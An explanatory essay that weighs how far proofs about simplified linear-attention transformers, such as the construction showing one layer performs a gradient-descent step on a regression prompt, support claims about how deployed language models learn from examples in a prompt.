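# How far theorems about toy transformers support claims about deployed language models

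## Transformers, in-context learning and their simplified versions

Almost every large language model, including GPT, is a transformer, which is a kind of neural network. Full-sized language models are too complicated for most mathematical proofs, so researchers prove theorems about small, simplified transformers. Other people then cite those theorems to explain the large models, propose changes to them, or argue that they are dangerous or limited. How well a theorem supports such claims depends on what the simplification removed and whether anyone has checked that the result still holds when it is put back.

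*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) reports experiments on networks much smaller than GPT. They had one to twelve layers and were trained on simple regression problems, mostly fitting a linear rule to ten numerical examples. In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, and gradient descent is the usual method for training a neural network. On its own, then, the title reads like an account of what happens when someone shows GPT a few examples.

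Many readers took the paper by von Oswald and colleagues as a claim about GPT. One of them, Blaine, writes in the Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* that the abstract seemed to explain how GPT learns from examples, but a closer reading turned up toy regression problems. People who work on AI safety had a particular reason to be excited. A network that runs gradient descent internally would be a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches or optimises for some objective, possibly a different one from its training objective. Von Oswald and colleagues encouraged some of this reaction by using the word "mesa-optimizers" in their abstract and conjecturing that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. They also write that they expect their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", but this caveat got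 less attention than the title.

### The transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 tokens if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. Practical systems fall in between, giving each common word its own token and splitting rarer words into segments such as "cious" or "pre". The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token in training. Most designs also add information about the token's position, because attention by itself captures little about word order.

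How the model transforms these vectors depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in its matrices. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. Pretraining sets the weights. The model runs over a very large body of text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

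Each layer, or block, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the feed-forward network multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts have a residual connection, which means that the layer adds each part's output to its input.

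Attention itself goes step by step. The layer multiplies the current token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query, $q$. For every token $i$ in view (in a language model, the current token and those before it) two more matrices produce a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of key and query is a single number, the token's score. Standard attention passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the scores directly. With $d$ for the length of the key vectors, the two are:

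$$\text{softmax attention:}\quad \sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(k_j^\top q/\sqrt{d})}\; v_i$$

$$\text{linear attention:}\quad \sum_i (k_i^\top q)\; v_i$$

If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and −1, softmax gives them weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. Doubling the query changes the softmax weights to about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, but it only doubles the linear output. With softmax, raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others, whereas in linear attention a token's contribution doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores.

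### In-context learning

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates in-context learning with a prompt similar to "sea – la mer, oysters – huître, the window – la fenêtre, cheese –". A capable model continues with "fromage", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate and the model's weights don't change. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt.

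The word "fromage" appears nowhere in the prompt. The model must have learned it in pretraining, and the examples only show which task the user wants done. Other prompts do supply something new. GPT-3, for example, could use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training, and they intend their term to cover both. A theorem about learning a rule from examples is clearly relevant if the model learns the task, but much less clearly so if the model recognises it.

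### Gradient descent, and what linear attention makes provable

Take $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct output $y_i$, and a small model that predicts $Wx_i$. The squared error is half the average of $\|Wx_i - y_i\|^2$. One step of gradient descent changes $W$ in the direction that reduces this error fastest:

$$W \;\leftarrow\; W - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

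The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), $W$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then one step takes $W$ to 0.5 and a second to 0.875. Further steps approach 2, the value that fits both examples.

Von Oswald and colleagues argue that, once a transformer's weights are fixed, its layers' arithmetic on the prompt has the same effect as a gradient step on a small linear model $W$, which exists only implicitly in the numbers passing through the network. This process is easy to confuse with pretraining, which applies a refined form of gradient descent, with a different measure of error, to the weights of the whole network.

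Dropping the softmax is what allows an exact proof. One can then regroup the sum in linear attention:

$$\sum_i (k_i^\top q)\,v_i \;=\; \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q$$

The layer builds a matrix from the prompt and multiplies the query by it. This matrix and the gradient step are both sums, over examples, of one vector times another transposed, and some choice of weights makes the two sums agree term by term. Adding softmax would break this exact match, because it would divide every term by a total that depends on all the other tokens.

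Other results use the same regrouping. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses linear attention to compute the error on regression prompts explicitly. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) describes how research moved from writing down suitable weights to analysing training, including a proof that an idealised training process on random regression problems produces a network that learns linear functions in context.

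### What the simplifications remove

Here, a toy model is a network simplified enough to prove theorems about or analyse completely. A deployed model is a large language model in real use that has been through pretraining and further training, and often uses written reasoning and tools. Six simplifications recur in the toy models, though few papers make all of them.

1. Linear attention replaces softmax attention, and the feed-forward network often goes as well. This removes the competition between tokens and much of the network's nonlinearity. The practice is current: *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) writes out softmax attention, replaces it with the linear kind to make the analysis easier, and merges the key and query matrices into one. *Context Collapse* defends the substitution partly because linear attention does at least as well as softmax attention on linear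 regression. That is thin support for a claim about language, since linear regression is the task that suits linear attention best. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) examines targets that pass a weighted sum of the inputs through a curve, and concludes that linear attention can learn only the linear component of the curve.

2. One layer stands in for dozens. Later layers in a deep network work on what earlier layers have produced, and a single layer has no such composition. Even a recent extension of the theory to written reasoning, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), runs its experiments on a single attention layer and synthetic regression.

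3. The theorist constructs the weights by hand. This removes training, and with it the difference between expressivity (what some setting of the weights could compute) and learnability (what training on finite data finds in practice). Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, calculate that at the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones are nowhere near that. Taken alone, this objection is weaker than it looks. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and two matrices full of nonzero entries can have a product that is almost all zeros. The lack of any account of how pretraining on text would arrive at such weights is the more serious gap.

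4. Pairs of numbers replace text. A typical token in these studies is an input and its correct output already joined together, so the network never has to work out what belongs with what. When von Oswald and colleagues split the pairs into separate tokens, they had to put the softmax back into the first layer before training worked. Meaning disappears too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is open about this: the regression set-up "deliberately removes language semantics", and its attraction is that statisticians already know the right answers. Blaine adds that a language prompt is ambiguous in a way that a list of number pairs is not. After "What is the capital of Germany?", the next line could sensibly be an answer or another quiz question.

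5. Researchers train the network directly on the task that it will do in context. In the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, every training example is a fresh regression problem with ten worked pairs and a query, and only the answer to the query counts towards the error. A language model trains on ordinary text, and its in-context learning emerges from that. Shen and colleagues regard these as two different abilities under one name. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise objects that the comparison with gradient descent passes over the training objective, the pretrained weights and the distribution of the training data.

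6. Numbers have unlimited precision. The proofs work with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed model commonly stores each number in 16 bits or fewer. Rounding makes little difference to one gradient step. It can make all the difference to theorems about what a transformer could compute in principle, because one real number with infinitely many digits can hold an unlimited amount of information.

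Some work tests whether results for simplified transformers still hold when a simplification is removed. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares training a softmax layer on finite prompts with training a linear layer on infinitely long ones, which lets some results for linear attention carry over to softmax attention when prompts are long enough. The model is still a single layer trained on linear regression, so most of the other simplifications remain.

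Linear attention has become a less artificial assumption, because some recent language models use forms of it in most of their layers. SemiAnalysis counts 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with one softmax layer for every three linear ones. Developers use linear attention to reduce the computation and memory that long prompts require. The matrix in the regrouped formula stays the same size however long the prompt grows, so the model can use it as a memory instead of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones. But the layers in these models differ from the one in the theorems. As *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains, Kimi's version can overwrite old entries in its memory, while plain linear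 attention only adds to them. Both models also have dozens of other layers and learned from text.

### What a deployed model has besides

Adding the missing pieces back to a toy transformer would give a pretrained language model, which is still quite different from a product like Claude or ChatGPT.

Deployed models train on text far more varied than any family of regression problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training data. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), notes that web-scale text breaks classical learning theory's assumption of independent samples from one fixed distribution. Toy regression problems are designed to satisfy that assumption.

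After pretraining, companies also train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or work as agents. For Solar Open 2, Upstage trained twelve specialist models for different domains and then distilled them into one. This further training changes the weights, so a theorem about the weights pretraining produces may not apply to the model people use.

Many deployed models generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the computation can take thousands of passes through the network, so a theorem about one pass covers only one step.

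Tools add computation from outside the network. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page (2026) describes a model that uses tools, works on engineering problems for days and coordinates hundreds of subagents. When such a system runs a program and reads the result, a proof that the network alone could not have computed that result does not limit what the whole system can compute.

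## A linear attention layer that performs gradient descent

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives weights for a linear attention layer that make its output on a regression prompt exactly equal to the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step. This is an equivalence theorem, a proof that a network computes the same thing as some other procedure, and it takes a few lines of algebra. The theorem does not establish whether training arrives at these weights, which becomes less clear as the network gets closer to a real transformer.

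### Updating the data instead of the weights

Only the vectors passing through a transformer change while it processes a prompt, so the proof starts by rewriting gradient descent as an operation on data. One gradient step changes the weights of a linear model by $\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$. After the step, the model's error on example $i$ is $(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i$. Moving one term across gives

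$$(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i \;=\; Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The left side is the new model's error on the old target, and the right side is the old model's error on a new target. The two are equal, so subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from every target has the same effect on the errors as adding $\Delta W$ to $W$.

For example, a model with a starting weight of 0 takes one gradient step on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a step size of 0.2 and the gradient averaged over both examples. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input and adding gives −10, so $\Delta W = -(0.2/2) \times (-10) = 1$. The new weight is 1 and the prediction at $x = 3$ is 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6. In the data version, the weight stays at 0 and the targets fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the part of each target that the new weight would leave unexplained.

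### The matrices

Each example is one token, $(x_i, y_i)$. The query token is $(x, -W_0x)$, where $W_0$ is the starting weight, so it is simply $(x, 0)$ when $W_0$ is zero. Besides the key, query and value matrices, the construction uses a projection matrix $P$, which multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it to the token. Von Oswald and colleagues choose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

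The key and query matrices keep a token's input and erase its output, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix computes the starting model's error on example $i$, which is $W_0x_i - y_i$, and $P$ supplies the step size. To the last part of token $j$, the layer therefore adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j \;=\; -\Delta W x_j$$

This is the data update. The layer updates the query token in the same way, changing its last entry from $-W_0x$ to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$. Flipping the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step. Each token contains $\Delta W$ only through its product with that token's input.

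In the example, the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are −2 and −4. A query of 3 gives scores of 3 and 6. The weighted sum is $3(-2) + 6(-4) = -30$, the projection scales it to −3, and the sign flip gives 3, as before.

Stacking layers repeats the step. A second layer with the same weights receives the updated tokens (1, 1) and (2, 2) and adds 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, because its second step takes the weight from 1 to 1.5.

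The starting weight and the step size are part of the layer's weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The construction leaves the query token out of the keys and values. Including it does not change the output when $W_0$ is zero, because the token's value is then zero.

### Putting the softmax back

Suppose softmax weights replace the raw scores, with the same keys and values (2 and 4 once the sign flip is included). At $x = 3$ the scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output is about 3.9. At $x = -3$ the weights swap and the output is about 2.1, whereas gradient descent gives −3. A softmax output is a weighted average of the values, so here it always lies between 2 and 4. Multiplying it by a constant would change that range, but the output still couldn't be positive at 3 and negative at −3.

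A second attention head can repair much of this. Heads run in parallel within a layer, each with its own matrices, and the layer adds up their outputs. For a small score $a$, $\exp(a)$ is roughly $1 + a$, which is the linear score plus an unwanted constant. If a second head has scores of the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the constants cancel. In the example, let one head multiply the scores by 0.1 and the other by −0.1, and multiply the difference between their outputs by 10:

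| | Prediction at $x = 3$ | Prediction at $x = -3$ |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3 | −3 |
| Linear attention | 3 | −3 |
| One softmax head | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Two softmax heads, subtracted | 2.98 | −2.98 |

The repair is less general than the table suggests. The softmax also divides by a total that depends on the prompt, and von Oswald and colleagues assume that the other matrices absorb this factor. Fixed matrices can't do that for every prompt. The multiplier of 10 suits these two examples, but with (1, 2) and (3, 6) the same pair of heads predicts about 11.7 at $x = 3$, where a gradient step gives 6. The pair of heads roughly uses each input's difference from the average input in the prompt, so it matches a gradient step best when the inputs average about zero, as they do in the regression tasks that von Oswald and colleagues used.

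Some other nonlinearities, such as ReLU, are easier to undo. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and keeps positive ones, so two heads can recover a linear score exactly, since $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$. *Transformers as Statisticians*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, uses ReLU attention to extend the construction beyond squared error. It proves that, for a broad class of convex losses, $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ gradient steps with an error that grows only in proportion to $L$. Because its networks use ReLU instead of softmax, the result doesn't directly cover the standard transformer.

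Extra layers can also relax the assumptions about the data. A feed-forward network placed before the attention layer can turn each input into a set of features. The attention layer then performs a gradient step on a linear model of those features, which lets the transformer fit curved functions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a network on sine waves, and it closely resembled a separately trained feature network whose last layer took one gradient step. An additional attention layer can combine inputs and outputs that arrive as separate tokens, but that layer is then unavailable for a gradient step. Their two-layer model with separate tokens matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train.

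### What training finds in a single layer

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer, starting from small random weights, on ten-dimensional regression problems. As a control they built a second layer from the construction, choosing the step size that gave the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks. They then compared the two layers on 10,000 validation tasks, using three measures:

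- the distance between the two predictions;
- the cosine similarity between the layers' sensitivities, meaning how each prediction changes as the query input changes;
- the distance between those sensitivities.

A linear layer's sensitivities are the weights of its implicit linear model. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two implicit models' weight vectors point in the same direction, but it doesn't reflect their size, so the comparison also needs the distances.

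On all three measures the match was almost perfect. Different calculations can produce matching outputs, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrix products looked like the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. The trained and constructed layers also lost accuracy at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training, and both diverged when applied repeatedly. When each update was scaled to 0.75 of its size, both kept reducing the loss for 50 repetitions. The agreement in the weights is the strongest of this evidence, and it is hard to ask for more from a model this small. The match depended on varied training data, since a layer trained repeatedly on the same 128 tasks failed to match.

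*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains why training would produce a layer that performs gradient descent. The paper assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with some covariance matrix and that each task's true weights come from a standard Gaussian. It then proves that a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible average loss by performing one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

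Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which gives each direction its own step size. Suppose the second coordinate of the inputs has a quarter of the variance of the first. On a long prompt, a plain gradient step that fully recovers the first weight recovers only a quarter of the second, so the best layer multiplies the step for the second weight by about four. On shorter prompts, the optimal matrix makes the steps smaller because fewer examples give a less reliable estimate. If every direction has the same variance, the matrix reduces to a single number and the best layer is the one von Oswald and colleagues constructed.

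That result locates the minimum without proving that training reaches it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, supply the missing proof for the same kind of data. They study gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over an unlimited supply of prompts. Training converges to a layer that predicts

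$$\hat y = (\Gamma^{-1} g)^\top x,\qquad g = \frac{x_1y_1 + \dots + x_My_M}{M},\qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I}{N}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances, $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt and $M$ is the number in the test prompt. The vector $g$ is the gradient step from a zero starting weight, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner. With ten-dimensional inputs of unit variance and ten examples per training prompt, applying $\Gamma^{-1}$ divides $g$ by 2.1, which gives a step size of about 0.48. The layer's excess error shrinks like $1/M + 1/N^2$, so if the training prompts are short, some error remains however many examples the test prompt contains.

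The proof needs special initial weights. The product of the projection and value matrices must start at zero except in the bottom right corner. The product of the key and query matrices must start at zero outside the block that compares inputs, and that block must have a particular symmetric form. The overall scale must also be small enough. The construction has zeros in the same places (for $W_0 = 0$), so the pattern is in place before training starts, and the theorem shows that training brings the other entries to the right values. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting weights to future work. Von Oswald and colleagues used ordinary small random weights and reached much the same solution, so the result probably depends less on the special start than the proof does.

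Both theorems describe a layer tuned to one distribution of inputs. The preconditioner is fixed after training, so the layer can't adapt it to an unusual prompt. If every input in a long prompt is twice as large as in training, the layer's predictions will be about four times too large. Least squares, which fits the line directly using the prompt's own covariance, would still be right. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on prompts with varied covariances doesn't remove this weakness from a linear layer. In their experiments, large nonlinear transformers did better. A limitation proved for a toy model, like an ability, may therefore be absent from a larger one.

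### Deeper models and GD++

If the construction carried over directly to deeper networks, a trained model with $K$ linear layers would perform $K$ plain gradient steps. It doesn't. Von Oswald and colleagues found that with two or more layers, the trained models generally did better than the same number of gradient steps, and their cosine similarity with plain gradient descent fell during training. To describe what these models were doing, they introduced a modified algorithm, GD++. It takes gradient steps as before but also transforms the inputs at each layer:

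$$x_j \;\leftarrow\; (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable number. The transformation helps when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent is slow in that case because a step size safe for the widest direction is too small for the narrow ones. GD++ changes a variation of $\lambda$ (an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$) to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, variations of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 1.5 and the next gradient step can make progress in both directions.

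For a network that applied one layer twice, GD++ with a single step size and a single $\gamma$ matched the trained model almost perfectly in both outputs and weights. For a network with five separate layers, GD++ needed a different step size and $\gamma$ for each layer. The outputs again matched closely, but the match weakened on inputs far from the training range, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now made the loss worse. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that the averaging failed because they needed a better correction for scale factors that interact across layers, but they didn't find one.

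The obvious objection is that GD++ was introduced only after plain gradient descent failed to describe the deeper models, and that it had extra parameters that could be tuned until it fit. A researcher who is free to keep modifying an algorithm will often find some version that fits, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. It also looks odd that one-layer models show no sign of GD++ if it works so much better than plain gradient descent.

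Several facts support it. Ten numbers are few compared with the hundreds of weights in each layer. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained the step sizes and $\gamma$ on the regression tasks themselves, so training rewarded accurate predictions, not resemblance to the transformer. The algorithm is also visible in the weights of a looped three-layer model, whose trained matrices had the extra diagonal entries that GD++ requires. The values of $\gamma$ that they read off trained two-layer models were close to those that best even out the variation in the data, although their calculation favours slightly larger values.

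One-layer models show no sign of the input transformation because a layer would transform the inputs at the same time as it computes the gradient step, so only a later layer could use the transformed inputs.

Ahn and colleagues add independent theoretical support. They study linear transformers of any depth, with certain blocks of the matrices fixed at zero. They prove that a family of weights implementing a preconditioned version of GD++ contains points where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, this version is exactly GD++. They then trained three-layer models on five-dimensional problems, and the weights converged to that family with a loss near zero. The theorem doesn't show that these points have the lowest possible loss, and the loss can have other points with zero gradient. The experiment also kept the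 same blocks at zero during training, so it couldn't have found solutions that use them.

This evidence makes GD++ a credible description of small linear transformers trained on regression, especially looped ones, but the objection still counts against the wider claim. Stacking the one-layer construction gave a wrong prediction for two-layer models. If adding one layer changes the algorithm, there is little reason to expect the one-layer result to describe a network with dozens of layers.

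### Trained models with softmax

Softmax weakens the match further. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head couldn't reach the loss of one gradient step. With two heads, the loss dropped sharply and the implicit models aligned much better, but a gap remained even though the trained heads' unwanted entries nearly cancelled, being almost equal in size and opposite in sign. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also worsened the match. They speculate that these effects become negligible in deep, wide transformers, but their experiments don't test this.

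In parallel work, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) kept the softmax and the feed-forward networks from the start. Its construction is more laborious. The paper shows that one transformer layer can copy, multiply, divide or linearly combine stored numbers, and it chains nine such operations to take a gradient step on a single example. Another chain computes an exact update for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Both constructions show only that suitable weights exist.

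Their trained models mostly did something other than gradient descent. On eight-dimensional problems without noise, a 16-layer model agreed closely with least squares and much less well with one gradient step. Depth changed the picture:

| Layers | Closest standard method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though still a poor fit |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the model's predictions followed ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty for that amount of noise. One simple interpretation is that a large enough model approaches the best possible answer using whatever method it learned in training. Many algorithms lead to the least-squares answer, including gradient descent run for long enough, so we can learn little about a model's intermediate steps from its agreement with that answer.

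To examine those steps, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recover intermediate quantities from the model's internal vectors. The probes could recover the sum of each input times its output, which both gradient descent and ridge regression use, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. That order fits both constructions. But nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, which suggests that the model stores these quantities differently from the constructions. Recovering a quantity also doesn't show that the model uses it.

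In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found a more precise way to tell the algorithms apart. The prediction after one gradient step is linear in each example's output, so an attacker who controls one example can force any answer. In the numerical example, changing (2, 4) to (2, −1) changes the prediction at $x = 3$ from 3 to 0. If a transformer performs the same gradient step, the altered prompt should produce the same wrong answer.

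The attack worked as calculated on trained single-layer linear transformers. On small GPT-2-style models, which have softmax and several layers, the altered prompts made predictions worse but didn't push them to the attacker's chosen value. Attacks also transferred poorly between these models and least squares, even though their predictions are very similar on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the GPT-2-style models don't implement one step of gradient descent, and they name von Oswald and colleagues' paper among those that had suggested they do.

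Attacks transferred well between small GPT-2-style models, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in the random seed used for training. The larger models may have learned different algorithms for the same regression task, or variants of one algorithm with different parameters. The attacks can't distinguish these explanations because they only measure differences in behaviour. All the models were trained only on linear regression, the task for which the theory was built.

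## The argument from a theorem to a deployed model

The claim that a linear attention layer performs gradient descent on its prompt rests on three theorems. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that weights exist that do this, Ahn and colleagues proved that the best weights for random regression problems implement a gradient descent step, and Zhang and colleagues proved that an idealised training process reaches those weights. The three theorems support claims of very different strength, although they are easy to cite as one result.

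### Five forms of theorem

Theorems about toy transformers differ in which weights they cover:

| Form | Example | Strongest claim it supports alone |
|---|---|---|
| Some weights do X | A linear attention layer can take one gradient step on its prompt | This architecture doesn't rule X out |
| The best weights for a toy task do X | On random regression problems, the layer with the lowest average error takes one gradient step | Any such layer that reaches the lowest error on this task does X |
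| Training on the toy task reaches weights that do X | Gradient flow from special starting weights converges to that layer | This training process, from this start, produces X |
| All weights satisfy X | A linear attention layer always multiplies the query by a matrix built from the prompt | Every model with this architecture has X, however it was trained |
| No weights do X | One linear attention layer can't compute ridge regression exactly | No amount of training gives this architecture X |

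A theorem that holds for all weights doesn't depend on training, so it applies to any deployed model whose architecture fits its assumptions. Examples include identities that treat a prompt as a rank-one change to the weights, and circuit bounds, which limit what any transformer can compute in one pass. Such a theorem also holds for random weights, so by itself it can't explain why a trained model learns from examples when an untrained one doesn't.

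A theorem about the best weights has a different weakness, because the best that a layer can do may be poor. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study noisy linear regression, for which ridge regression is the optimal method. Ridge regression has to invert a matrix built from the inputs, and a single linear attention layer can't do that. The closest it can get is one gradient step, with implicit weights $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with noise variance $\sigma^2$, their formula for the best step size works out to

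$$\eta = \frac{1}{n+d+1+\sigma^2}$$

With ten examples in ten dimensions and almost no noise, this step leaves 52% of the squared error from always answering zero, while ridge regression leaves almost none.

Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, including the outputs of random neural networks of any depth. The best layer still took one gradient step on a linear model. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complicated structure in the data. If so, the gradient step reflects how little one layer can do, and a deeper network is less likely to be limited to it. They defend studying such a weak model on the grounds that a language model performs many tasks with the same weights, so its capacity for each task may be limited too. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't support.

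Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses that readers often confuse. The weaker one is that, for a given task, there exist weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger one is that this equivalence holds for any weights that result from pretraining and any well-defined task. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues proves only a version of the weaker hypothesis. The stronger hypothesis is very demanding, though, since a single pretrained model that didn't match gradient descent on a single task would refute it. Most people who cite the theorem need an intermediate claim, that the equivalence holds for the models and tasks they care about.

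### Five premises

Suppose someone cites one of these theorems to argue that ChatGPT learns from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent. The argument needs five premises:

1. The theorem is true.
2. The deployed model meets the theorem's assumptions, or departs from them harmlessly.
3. Training selects what the theorem merely permits.
4. The words in the theorem mean what the same words mean in the claim.
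5. The effect is large enough to matter.

If any of the five premises is false, the argument fails, although its conclusion may still be true for another reason. Even if each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

The theorem is usually the most reliable part of the argument. Proofs can contain mistakes, and checking them by computer guards against this. Testing an exact equivalence takes less work: run the construction on a few prompts and compare the outputs, since one mismatch would refute it. A more common problem is that the theorem is true but the citation leaves out a condition. The title *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* doesn't mention that the proof by Zhang and colleagues covers one linear attention layer with special starting weights.

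Every toy model makes assumptions that are false of deployed models, so pointing this out isn't yet an objection to the second premise. The objection has to be that the difference changes the result. Prompt length is a case where one can calculate this. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues multiplies the attention output by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, and Shen and colleagues ask how a model with fixed weights could adjust this factor to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by building a division by prompt length into their layer. The division matters a great deal. Take a layer tuned to prompts with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, and measure its error as a percentage of the error from always answering zero:

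| Examples in the prompt | Fixed factor | Division by prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 40 | 182% | 34% |

With a fixed factor and 40 examples, the layer's predictions would be less accurate than if it ignored the prompt. The softmax attention in real transformers takes a weighted average, so its output doesn't grow with the number of examples as the simplified layer's does.

Researchers can test a doubtful assumption by measuring it in the deployed model, provided that they measure what the theorem requires. Shen and colleagues counted near-zero weights, which did not meet this condition. Researchers can also relax one assumption at a time and check whether the result still holds. Ahn and colleagues replaced linear attention with ReLU attention and proved that, for inputs that vary equally in all directions, the best single layer has much the same structure as before. Adding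 a second layer, however, changed the algorithm from plain gradient descent to GD++. Even if a result holds under each of two changes separately, it may not hold under both together.

The third premise concerns training, where constructions have a poor record. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested the predictions of seven theories about what transformers can compute against the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. They found that predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. One reason they give is that the "easy" predictions tend to rely on handmade constructions, which training may never find.

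Altabaa and colleagues also found a case where the theories' prediction was right but their explanation was probably wrong. Several of the theories imply that transformers can't compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Small transformers did fail at this task, but they couldn't fit even their training examples. This suggests that training failed to find suitable weights, not that none existed.

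Evidence for the third premise therefore has to come from trained models, and accurate answers aren't enough, because many methods produce them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) lists least squares, gradient descent, Bayesian inference and selection among several algorithms as proposed explanations of in-context learning, and concludes that the theory is unsettled even for the simple functions on which in-context learning is known to work. All these explanations predict that relevant examples help. To choose between them, researchers need a prediction that only one of them makes, such as the particular wrong answer that Anwar and colleagues tried to force by altering one example.

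Measurements of how closely a language model's internal changes resemble those of gradient descent need a baseline, such as the score of an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as high as the trained model, the resemblance comes from the architecture or the scoring method and is not evidence that training selected gradient descent.

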